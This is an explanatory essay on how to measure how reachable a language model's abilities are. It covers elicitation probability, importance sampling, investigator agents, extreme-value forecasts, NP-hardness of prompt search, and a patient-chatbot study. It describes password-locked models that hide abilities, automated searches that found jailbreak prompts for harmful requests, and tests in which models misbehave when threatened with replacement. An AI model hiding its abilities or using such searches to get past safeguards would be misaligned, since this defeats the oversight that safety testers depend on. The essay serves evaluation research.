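Suppose a model solves 90% of problems when it writes a plan first and 10% when it doesn't, and that it writes a plan 20% of the time. Its success rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. If a reminder would make it write a plan 80% of the time, its success rate with the reminder would be 74%. Now suppose the model reminds itself, with the same effect, in a quarter of its runs without any help, and writes a plan 20% of the time in the rest. Its overall success rate is then 0.25 × 74% + 0.75 × 26% = 38%.

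We could add a text that prompts the reminder, and another that prompts that text, but the same sum would include them all. We can estimate the total just by making the plain request many times and counting the successes. The count already includes any successes in which the model prompted itself to write the reminder, so we don't have to know whether it can do that.

The model's series also ends, because its first text is a request that the model didn't write. We can ask what the model can do in response without asking whether it could have made the request. In Broad's series, by contrast, the addict's earliest decision raised the same question as the latest.

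Models can also write some requests themselves. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had GPT-4o invent tasks to test its own abilities, attempt them and mark the results. In 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 tasks that it judged new and interesting, and its marking mostly agreed with people's, though less so on the hardest tasks. But the researchers wrote the instruction to invent tasks and the software that repeated it, so people still had to start the process.

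### Why stop at an ordinary request

There is a good reason to stop at an ordinary request, even though a request is also a prompt. The request specifies the task, and until something does, the model has no particular task to succeed or fail at. We don't think less of a tennis player's serve because she waits for the umpire to call "play". A hint about how to do the task, or about how to get good work out of this model, gives the model help beyond specifying the task.

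So a text can reasonably count as an ordinary request if someone could write it knowing what they want but not how to do it or how the model works. "Solve this problem" qualifies, and so does a full description of the problem. The repeated reminder in *Live-SWE-agent* doesn't qualify, because Xia and colleagues wrote it knowing what helps agents. Some cases will be borderline, such as "think carefully", which people say to each other without any knowledge of language models.

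Ordinary requests also differ from one another. Jo found that the same instruction worked every time by itself and never inside one long commercial prompt, so testing a single plain request may mislead us. We need to test a range of requests, because a model may reliably elicit its own ability in response to some and hardly ever in response to others.

Success on an ordinary request is good evidence of ability, but not its definition. If it were, the password-locked models would have lacked the skills that their passwords brought out, and a model that politely refuses would lack every skill it refuses to use. Their failures show that an ordinary request doesn't lead them to use the ability. Likewise, we say that offering Lehrer's man the bowl doesn't lead him to use his arm, although nobody doubts that his arm works.

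### Whether training creates the ability

Another objection is that training a model to reason at length creates the ability that self-elicitation seems to reveal. If so, the model's success with written reasoning isn't evidence of what it could do before the training.

Some results suggest that training mostly makes a model succeed more often at problems it could already sometimes solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once when it was sampled 64 times on each. With 256 attempts at each competition problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model also caught up with the trained model, solving 61.6% at least once compared with the trained model's 61.4%.

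Counting a problem as solved if one attempt in 256 succeeds is generous. Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23% of the problems. Ran and colleagues checked for this kind of luck by rerunning their untrained models' rare correct solutions with different numbers. Only about half still gave the right answer.

Their training results nevertheless support the view that reinforcement learning builds on what a model already does. In 19 cases, an untrained model never solved a kind of problem in many attempts, and reinforcement learning fixed only 3 of them. We would expect this if training can only reinforce successes that occur. When every attempt fails, every attempt earns the same reward, so the rewards don't indicate how to change the model.

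However, training can get round this if the rewards are more informative. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for a puzzle game, so that no model could have learned it beforehand. On one family of puzzles, a small model found no complete solution in 128 attempts at each, and rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The researchers then rewarded partial solutions according to how many tests they passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete ones. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100%, including on puzzles it hadn't trained on.

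It is hard to describe this as revealing an ability the model already had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that such abilities arise when training improves smaller steps that the model can already do sometimes, until it can combine them into solutions it never produced before. For example, if a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it will get all ten right in about 0.6% of attempts. If training raises the figure for each step to 95%, the model will succeed about 60% of the time, even though only the reliability of the steps has changed.

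The objection is therefore right about some abilities, but it concerns where they came from. If we identify a model by its weights, as Harding and Sharadin do, training produces a different model. When that model reasons from a plain request to the right answer, it has the ability, whatever its training added. Similarly, if therapy enables Lehrer's man to take red candies, he can take them afterwards, but this doesn't settle whether he could before.

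We can judge what a model could do before training by looking at what the training supplied. Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked a model's programming ability with a single worked solution, which was too short to have taught it to program. Ran and colleagues also found that one worked example, followed by reinforcement learning, was enough in 5 of 9 cases, but their examples contained the formula that the model had failed to produce. In another experiment, a copy of the model with the right formula in its prompt guided the training, and accuracy on 7 kinds of problem rose from 0% to 70.7%. When the copy had the formula for a different kind of problem, accuracy stayed at 0%. The untrained model could already use the right formula when given it, so the training had mainly supplied the formula, or a way of reaching it.

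## Measuring how hard an eliciting prompt is to find

Ran and colleagues could put the right formula into a model's prompt because they already knew which formula it needed. Usually nobody knows what text would bring out an ability, so someone has to search for that text. Reachability is how likely a given searcher is to find an eliciting prompt, or how many resources the search would take.

How hard a prompt is to find depends on both the searcher and the model. A program that tries a million prompts may easily find one that a person who gives up after ten would miss. A measure of reachability therefore has to specify who or what is searching and how long the search may last, as well as the model, its background conditions and what counts as success.

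### The chance that a prompt works

Let P(x) be the probability that the searcher tries the prompt x, and let s(x) be the probability that the model shows the behaviour when it gets x. The elicitation probability is then:

p = the sum of P(x) × s(x) over every prompt x

In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, defines the quantity this way for models that always give the same output to the same input, so s(x) is either 0 or 1.

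We can estimate p by drawing prompts at random according to P, giving each one to the model once and counting the successes. A searcher who makes k independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the probability p that a single prompt succeeds is 0.0001, a searcher who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who tries 30,000 has about a 95% chance.

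If n prompts all fail, we can be 95% confident that p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. So if 3,000 prompts all fail, p is probably below about 0.1%. That may still be too high, because if people send the model a million such prompts a day, a rate just below 0.1% would mean nearly 1,000 successes a day. Simple counting cannot measure much smaller probabilities. Wu and Hilton (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample of ordinary size will almost always contain no successes, whether p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

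The same formulas apply when someone repeats a single prompt. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, asked small models each mathematics question 256 times. If all 256 answers were wrong, they could be 95% confident that the model's chance of a right answer was below about 1.2%. A threshold like this is needed because a model that samples its words has some chance of giving any answer, so it would otherwise count as able to solve every problem.

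Kim and colleagues also point out that the number of attempts can change which model looks better. Suppose one model solves half of the questions 90% of the time and never solves the others, while a second model solves every question 20% of the time. With one attempt per question, the first averages 45% and the second 20%. With 20 attempts per question, the second solves about 99% of the questions at least once, while the first solves only 50%.

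### What the average leaves out

Two models can have the same elicitation probability but differ in how hard the behaviour is to elicit, depending on how someone searches for it. Suppose one model shows a behaviour in one run out of 10,000 whatever the prompt, and the other shows it every time under one prompt in 10,000 and never under the rest. Someone who draws a new prompt at random for each run is equally likely to elicit the behaviour from either model. But someone who draws a single prompt and repeats it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of success with the first model and only a 0.01% chance with the second. If anyone finds the prompt that always works on the second model, they can share it, and others can then use it to elicit the behaviour without searching.

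So we need to know how s(x) varies between prompts, not just its average. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated search to collect over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, some harmless and some dangerous. They then sampled many responses to estimate how often each behaviour appeared. Some appeared in 1% of responses and others consistently. These figures estimate s(x) for prompts the search had already found, but not how likely anyone is to write those prompts.

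The formula for k attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent. Someone who has failed ten times will often write an eleventh prompt much like the others, so they may do worse than the formula predicts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that investigated a model with a hidden goal and identified the goal 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 43% with four agents and 75% with ten. The agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so they may have repeated each other's mistakes. The step that combined their findings may also have sometimes missed a right answer.

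### Where the prompts come from

The elicitation probability, p, depends on the distribution of prompts. For one of Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, p is nearly 1 if every prompt contains the password and the model is good at the task, and close to the weak model's success rate if no prompt does.

The best distribution of prompts would often be the one real users produce, but a tester may not have it before release. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) instead use a program to generate scenarios for a behaviour the researcher specifies, and measure how often and how severely the behaviour appears. Other researchers can reproduce the resulting figure, but a 5% rate in generated scenarios may not mean a 5% rate among users.

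In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) draw random numbers and convert them into strings of tokens using the internal vocabulary of a separate model, instead of trying to imitate users. This lets them give every model exactly the same distribution of prompts. They measured two behaviours, giving answers that are far too long and giving answers that repeat themselves.

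Long answers of this kind may be too rare to count directly, so Eshra and colleagues break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, the chance that an answer exceeds 8,000 words is the chance that it exceeds 1,000, times the chance that an answer over 1,000 exceeds 3,000, times the chance that an answer over 3,000 exceeds 8,000. If each chance is one in ten, the overall chance is one in a thousand, and we can estimate it without waiting for such a long answer to turn up in ordinary sampling. Eshra and colleagues could estimate a probability this way from as few as 200 responses.

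Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates varied substantially between models and between distributions built from different vocabularies, so they warn against reading the estimates as the rates that users would see. The estimates are useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but even that comparison might differ with prompts that people write.

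### How natural the prompt is

We might instead measure how likely the prompt is as ordinary text. We can estimate this by multiplying the probabilities that a language model gives to the prompt's tokens in turn. The usual measure is:

unnaturalness of x = −log₂ P(x)

Here P(x) is the language model's probability for the prompt, and the result is in bits. Each extra bit means the prompt is half as likely. We need only the prompt and a language model to score it.

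Suppose each token of a readable prompt has a probability of about one in eight, or three bits. A twenty-token prompt then takes 60 bits, while twenty tokens chosen at random take about 312, as we saw earlier. This is one sense in which a line of gibberish is harder to find than a sentence.

However, the measure penalises length. An ordinary request of 500 tokens takes about 1,500 bits at the same rate, so it counts as far less natural than the gibberish. Dividing by the number of tokens avoids this, since the request then scores 3 bits per token and the gibberish 15.6. But the average doesn't measure how likely anyone is to write the prompt.

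A more serious problem is that measuring how hard it is to find one particular prompt makes an ability look harder to reach than it is, because a searcher can use any prompt that works. If a billion wordings would work equally well and are equally likely, the chance of finding any of them is a billion times the chance of finding a particular one. A factor of a billion is about 30 bits, so if each wording takes 60 bits to find, finding any of them takes only about 30.

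Some readable prompts are also hard to find. A password might be an ordinary sentence about a lighthouse that nobody would think to write in a request for help with a program. The relevant probability is that someone who wants the task done would write the prompt, which can differ greatly from the prompt's probability as text.

### Estimating successes that are too rare to count

The sum that defines p has a useful consequence. If the searcher could draw prompts mostly from the kinds that work, successes would be common, and we could then correct for having chosen those kinds too often. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let q(x) be the probability of drawing x from the new distribution. Then:

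p = the average of s(x) × P(x) / q(x) over prompts drawn from q

This is true as long as q can draw every prompt that P can draw and that sometimes works.

For example, suppose a model translates a rare dialect only when the request opens with a greeting in that dialect, and then only half the time. If one request in 10,000 opens this way, p is 0.00005, and we would need to draw 20,000 requests on average to see one success. Now suppose we make half our requests open with the greeting. In a sample of 100, about 50 will do so, and about 25 of these will succeed. Such requests are 5,000 times more common in our sample than in the original distribution, so we count each success as 1/5,000 of a success. With 25 successes, our estimate is 25/5,000 divided by 100, or 0.00005, which equals p.

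We need to know P and q and have a good guess about which prompts work. If the model also translates the dialect whenever someone mentions a certain island, but q rarely draws requests that mention it, our sample will probably contain none of them and our estimate will be too low. We couldn't detect this error from the sample. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than a method that extrapolates from a model's internal calculations, and that both did better than simple counting.

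Researchers have also adapted these ideas to study rare responses to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate the chance of harmful output for a given request. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies unusual continuations from a small model trained on children's stories, such as those with extreme reading difficulty.

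In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model produces rare harmful behaviours by using a less safety-trained variant in which those behaviours are common. They mix the two models' scores for the next word in various proportions and extrapolate from the mixtures to the original model. For Qwen 3 4B, this took a thirtieth of the samples that counting would require. A commenter on their post objects that the variant may produce the behaviour in a different way. For example, the original model might be most likely to insult someone with one word and the variant with another. Mixing in the variant would then make only the variant's word more common, and the extrapolation would miss the insults that the original model produces.

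### A lower bound from the prompts we have found

Importance sampling also leads to a guarantee. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. For example, the average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, whose logarithm to base 10 is about 1.7, while the logarithms of 1 and 100 are 0 and 2, which average 1. Applying this to the formula for p gives:

log p ≥ the average of log s(x) + log P(x) − log q(x) over prompts drawn from q

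The right-hand side is a lower bound on log p for any q. The bound is higher when prompts drawn from q usually work and are likely under P, and when q spreads its probability over many prompts.

Suppose 100 possible requests open with the greeting, each has a probability of one in a million, and each works half the time. If q draws equally from all of them, the bound is exactly right, at 0.00005. If q always draws the same one, the bound is 0.0000005, which is valid but a hundred times too low. A search that returns one working prompt therefore gives much less information about p than a search that returns many different ones.

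The bound can also be useless. If q gives any probability to a prompt that never works, log s(x) is minus infinity for that prompt, and so is the average. If successes are very rare, we can't measure log s(x) accurately.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had this difficulty when it trained AI agents to search for rare behaviours. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explained that the agents got too little reward to learn from, since almost every attempt failed. Transluce's answer was to sample from a separate model that proposes responses, which gives a smoother reward. We can see why this might work by applying the same inequality to responses:

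log s(x) ≥ the average of log g(y) + log M(y | x) − log r(y) over responses y drawn from r

Here M(y | x) is the probability that the tested model gives response y to prompt x, g(y) is a score between 0 and 1 for how well y fits the description of the behaviour, and r is the proposal model's distribution. The proposal model can write responses that fit, so we only have to calculate how likely the tested model is to give them. A prompt that raises the probability from one in a billion to one in a million gets a better score, although sampling from the tested model would probably produce no successes at either probability.

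Transluce's propensity bound, or PRBO, is a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language, according to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. Transluce's agents used it to search for realistic prompts for Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and they found harmful responses to prompts that seemed ordinary. Because the bound gives only a minimum, a low value can't show that a model is safe. The behaviour may be rare, or the search may have been poor.

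### Investigator agents

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train a language model, the investigator, to write prompts that produce a chosen response from another model. The training rewards prompts that make the response likely, with extra terms for variety and readability. When both terms have a weight of one, the total reward equals the right-hand side of the lower bound on log p, with the investigator as q. Training then pushes the investigator towards drawing each prompt as often as that prompt would have come before the response in ordinary text.

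The weights matter because an investigator can rely too heavily on one strategy. In some of Li and colleagues' runs, it learned mainly to ask the model to repeat the response. Such a prompt works, but it contains the whole answer. Li and colleagues therefore trained further investigators with a penalty for strategies that earlier ones had used.

The investigator models found a working prompt for every harmful request in a subset of a standard test set when the model being tested was Llama-3.1 8B, and for 98% when it was Llama-3.3 70B. They also elicited false statements in 85% of cases, and over 80% of a set of strange behaviours. These Llama models are now old. The figures also measure how often a trained searcher finds at least one working prompt for each target, so a model could score 100% even if its elicitation probability among users were one in a million.

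Optimising a test until a behaviour appears makes it harder to learn why it appeared. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied whether models act in ways their users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message. Their first tests typically found no cases, so they had to change the tests to get any. Suppose a test includes a threat to replace the model, and researchers keep adjusting the test until the model misbehaves. If they then remove the threat, the misbehaviour may become rarer only because they had tuned every other detail to the version with the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by trying each change on randomly chosen versions of a test and randomly chosen models.

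### The best score for a given budget

The cost of a search is easiest to see as a curve. Suppose a searcher tries b prompts and keeps the one with the highest success rate:

best score at budget b = the expected value of the highest s(x) among the b prompts

To draw the curve, we have to record every prompt the searcher tries, in order, and repeat the search enough times to average out luck. We also need a separate set of questions for scoring the winning prompts, because a search can overfit the questions it uses. We can measure the budget in prompts, computing time, money or hours of a person's work.

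Suppose three models each solve a certain kind of puzzle 80% of the time under the best prompt, and a searcher draws prompts at random from the same distribution for all three.

- Model A solves 50% of the puzzles under most prompts and 80% under one prompt in 10,000.
- Model B solves 10% under most prompts and 80% under one prompt in 50.
- Model C solves 10% under most prompts and 80% under one prompt in a million.

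The expected best score is the usual score plus the possible improvement times the chance of having found a better prompt. For model B, after 100 prompts, this is 10% + 70% × (1 − 0.98^100), or about 71%.

| Prompts tried | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 11% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 23% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | 71% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 80% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 80% | 11% |
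| 100,000 | 80% | 80% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 80% | 54% |
| 10,000,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The models have the same best score, but on average score model A is far ahead and B and C are almost the same. Neither score shows that someone willing to try 100 prompts should choose model B, or that for them model C might as well lack the ability to do better than 10%. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, all three models have the ability if each really tries under its best prompt and 80% is reliable enough, but the curves show that it is much harder to bring out in some than in others.

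Each curve depends on the search method as well as the model, so a better search might achieve more with the same budget. A searcher who learns from partial successes might find model C's best prompt much sooner, unless the prompts close to it work no better than the others. With the same amount of computing, the search in *BLOOM-WILT* raised the average score for the presence of one harmful behaviour in Qwen3.5-4B from 51% to 100%.

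Chowdhury and colleagues report that automated search often exploits gaps in the definition of a behaviour, especially when the behaviour is hard to elicit. They had people check what the search found and revised the definitions until the automatic judge's verdicts matched the people's. Without such checks, a curve may rise because the search has found prompts that the judge wrongly scores as successes.

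### Fine-tuning as a measure of cost

Harding and Sharadin suggest a shortcut. If a small amount of fine-tuning, relative to the computing that went into training the model, is enough to make it do a task, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. They propose that the fine-tuning budget needed might be a natural proxy for how hard the ability is to elicit, although they leave this to future work. As a formula:

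relative cost = computing used for the smallest successful fine-tuning / computing used for the original training

Training the model requires access to its weights and either a set of examples or a way to reward success. It avoids the need to imagine every possible prompt, because it can directly change how the model responds to a plain request.

But fine-tuning can be easy when finding the right prompt is practically impossible. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of a hidden ability by fine-tuning on one good example, though nobody could have guessed the password that unlocked it. This doesn't help a user who can only type requests. Fine-tuning can also teach the model the ability instead of just bringing it out. To estimate how much it teaches, we could give the same training to a similar model that lacks the ability and compare the results.

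### Forecasting what a larger search would find

Testers usually can't afford to try as many prompts as users will. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate from a small test how the highest s(x) will grow with the number of prompts. They call s(x) the elicitation probability of a single prompt, so the phrase has a narrower meaning in their work than the average p. They use it to define three kinds of risk:

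- The worst-query risk is the highest s(x) among n prompts.
- The behaviour frequency is the fraction of prompts for which s(x) is above some threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one success when the model answers each of n prompts once, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − s(x)) over all the prompts.

The aggregate risk can be high even if no prompt works reliably. If each of 100,000 prompts works on average once in 100,000 runs, running each prompt once gives a 63% chance that at least one works.

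Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. They give each prompt the score ψ = −log(−log s(x)), which rises as s(x) rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is large. The top 1/n of prompts therefore start at a score Q(n), where:

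log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, so Q(n) rises with n. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and then substitute a larger n.

This means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log s(x) by the same fraction. Suppose the best prompt in 100 works once in a million runs (10⁻⁶), and the best in 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). In base 10, −log s(x) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If this continues, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, so we would expect the best of 100,000 prompts to work in about 1.7% of runs.

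To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for harmful information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 of the requests and compared them with the results for up to 90,000 others. For the worst-query risk, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence.

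However, the average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were much closer than this, so some must have been very far off. To save computing, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular answer rather than of any useful answer. A smaller experiment counted useful answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half of the time.

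The forecasts can also help a searcher decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues compared prompts written by Claude 3.5 Haiku with prompts written by the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the same total cost. Sonnet's prompts were better, but in one example the money was better spent on ten times as many prompts from Haiku. Over 223 comparisons, the forecasts chose the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two models differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

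The method assumes that the pattern of scores in a small test continues in a larger one. Model C breaks this assumption. If we test it on 1,000 prompts, the ten highest scores will almost certainly all be 10%, with no sign that one prompt in a million scores 80%. A password-locked model is an extreme case of the same problem. Jones and colleagues also assume that users draw prompts from the same distribution as the testers, but they note that people trying to misuse a model may change their prompts in response to its answers. They also note that they tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test contained.

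### Outputs within reach of a short prompt

Some researchers ignore the searcher and ask only whether a working prompt exists. In control theory, which studies how to steer systems such as aircraft, the reachable set is the set of states into which the available controls can bring the system. The corresponding set for a language model is:

R(k) = all outputs y for which some prompt of at most k tokens makes the model produce y

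According to Yu and colleagues, Bhargava and others used control theory in 2023 to study whether prompts of up to k tokens can move a model's outputs closer to a target. The length of the shortest prompt that produces a right answer is then a measure of how hard the ability is to reach.

This measure doesn't depend on anyone's writing habits, but it is a poor guide to how hard a prompt is to find unless k is tiny. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 one-token prompts, which would take less than a minute to try at a thousand prompts a second. The 2.5 billion two-token prompts would take 29 days, and the 125 trillion three-token prompts would take almost 4,000 years. A ten-token prompt could be a common phrase that anyone would write or a string that nobody will ever find.

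### Why a failed search doesn't prove absence

If we could determine from a model's weights whether a working prompt exists, we wouldn't have to try every prompt. Yu and colleagues proved in 2026 that this problem is NP-complete. In their version, we are given a transformer, a set of questions with answers, a standard of performance and a limit on the prompt's length that depends on the length of the answers. We must decide whether any prompt within the limit gets the transformer to meet the standard.

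A problem is in the class NP if we can check a proposed solution quickly, as with a completed sudoku. Here the solution is a prompt, and we check it by running the model. An NP-complete problem is one in NP that is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. So no method can quickly decide, for every model and task, whether a suitable prompt exists, unless every problem whose solutions we can check quickly is also one we can solve quickly.

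The proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. It asks whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that a set of conditions, each involving three of the variables, all hold. For any such puzzle, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer and a task for which a working prompt exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to tell whether a working prompt exists would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The result holds even for a single question and a model that always chooses its most likely next token. Finding the best prompt within the limit is at least as hard, so in general we can't expect to know where a curve of best scores will level off.

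The proof is about the worst case and uses transformers built for the purpose, so it doesn't show that a search of any particular model will be slow. Searches for prompts often succeed on models that people use. But the proof explains why a failed search usually can't show by itself that no working prompt exists. Anyone can quickly check a prompt that a search finds, but there is generally no similarly quick way to check that there was none to find.

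A failed search is still evidence that a model lacks an ability, and we can estimate how strong that evidence is by running the same search on models in which we have deliberately hidden abilities. Suppose we initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden ability. If the search finds 95 out of 100 planted abilities and then fails on this model, the chance falls to about 1%. If it finds half of them, the chance falls only to about 11%. This calculation assumes that an ability hidden by accident is as easy to find as one that researchers planted, which Greenblatt and colleagues warned may not be true.

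## Reachable by whom: ordinary users, experts and automated search

Most people who use a language model never run the kind of search researchers use to find hidden abilities. They ask a question, perhaps reword it once or twice, and act on the answer. Unlike researchers, they usually have no way to score the answers, so they may not know which wording worked best.

### What a model can do and what someone can do with it

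Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can do something from the claim that a particular user can do it with the model. They note that a model might be unable to create malware even though inexperienced programmers can create it by using the model. For instance, the model might write only harmless-looking pieces of a program, which the programmer then puts together. Conversely, a model can have an ability that most people don't know how to bring out.

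If a user would get the right answer from a model by typing a certain sentence, but has no idea which sentence, she is like Lizzie in Mandelkern and colleagues' example, who doesn't know which button turns on the autopilot. The model's answer to that sentence may be good evidence of what the model can do, but what the user can do with the model depends on whether she would think of the sentence.

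Harding and Sharadin also distinguish a model's general ability from its "deployment-specific" ability, which is its ability in a particular product. To test deployment-specific ability, we use the kinds of question that the model will face in that product, hold fixed whatever its users can't change, and vary the rest. Users of a web chatbot can change only the prompt, and some customer-service programs restrict them further to a fixed menu of questions.

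A model can have the ability needed in a particular deployment without having the general ability. Similarly, an auctioneer could employ Kevin to spot forged vases even if Kevin had only memorised every vase the auctioneer sells.

Typical users may still not bring out an ability that a model has in a particular deployment. Anyone can type anything into a web chatbot, so on Harding and Sharadin's account the chatbot might count as able to identify an illness because it does so reliably when a doctor describes the symptoms. Patients who use the chatbot might never describe them that way.

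### Patients and chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Oxford, measured how large this gap can be. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a website they trusted.

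When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios and asked them directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

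The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so listing more conditions gave it more chances, and the participants named only 1.33 on average. Choosing an action doesn't have this problem, because everyone picked one of five options. On that task, the models on average still scored at least 12 percentage points higher alone than with people, although for Llama 3 the difference could have been chance.

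People often left out information in these conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them closely and found that in 16 the first message described only part of the problem. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. This may help explain why the models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations.

People were also hardly better than chance at picking out the models' good suggestions. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions people gave as their final answers.

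Reachability depends on whether the searcher can recognise success, as well as on how many prompts they try. A searcher who can score every attempt can keep the best one, but a patient asking a chatbot for a diagnosis has no correct answers to check against. Suppose the chatbot gives her the right diagnosis in a third of its replies, independently each time. If she asks ten times, there is a 98% chance that she will see the right diagnosis at least once. But if she can't tell which reply is right and picks one at random, her chance of ending up with the right diagnosis is still only a third.

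The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human users, predicted these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20% of people using them handled the matching scenario correctly. Bean and colleagues also told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. Tests that use one model to imitate the users of another may therefore misrepresent how easily people can reach an ability.

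The participants used the models in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. The participants were also reading about an invented illness rather than worrying about a real one. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether people using them would also do better.

### What skilled users do differently

Part of a user's skill is putting more detail in the prompt. In a small experiment, *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short prompts, such as "Plan a vacation in Europe", with longer versions that added a role or rules, some context and a format for the answer. The average score for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok was 5.67 out of 8 with the short prompts, 7.50 with the longer ones, and 6.67 when the model first asked the user one to three questions. Programming improved most, from 4.67 to 7.83, but its short prompt was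 just "Generate code for user input".

The experiment had only four tasks, and the people who ran the prompts judged the answers themselves. It is also unclear whether the longer prompts brought out any ability, since someone who adds a budget and a list of favourite foods to a request for a holiday plan has asked for something more definite. The patients had the same difficulty. They needed to know which facts about themselves were worth mentioning, not tricks for getting good work out of a language model.

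The form of a question also affects the answer. Some of Bean and colleagues' participants asked, for example, whether their symptoms could be due to stress, which narrowed the replies they could get. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that how users phrase their messages affects sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear.

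### Whom the official guidance has in mind

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to fulfil these duties, and those who don't must show that they comply by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

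The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that deals with dangerous abilities. Developers who sign it must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, such as better scaffolding, more computing time, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are assessing. They must also match the model's expected use, for example by giving it the same tools it will have in products.

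The Code therefore assumes a malicious searcher, but the searcher's skill depends on the scenario, so one developer might test against an amateur and another against a well-funded team. The Code's glossary describes outsiders who might attack the developer itself as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros, but the provision on elicitation contains no such figures.

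The requirement to match the expected use doesn't cover what ordinary users type either, because it concerns tools and scaffolding. A developer could comply by testing a medical chatbot on complete descriptions that no patient would write. The Code separately requires tests to have external validity, meaning that their results should hold outside the test, and a strict reading of this might cover ordinary users' prompts.

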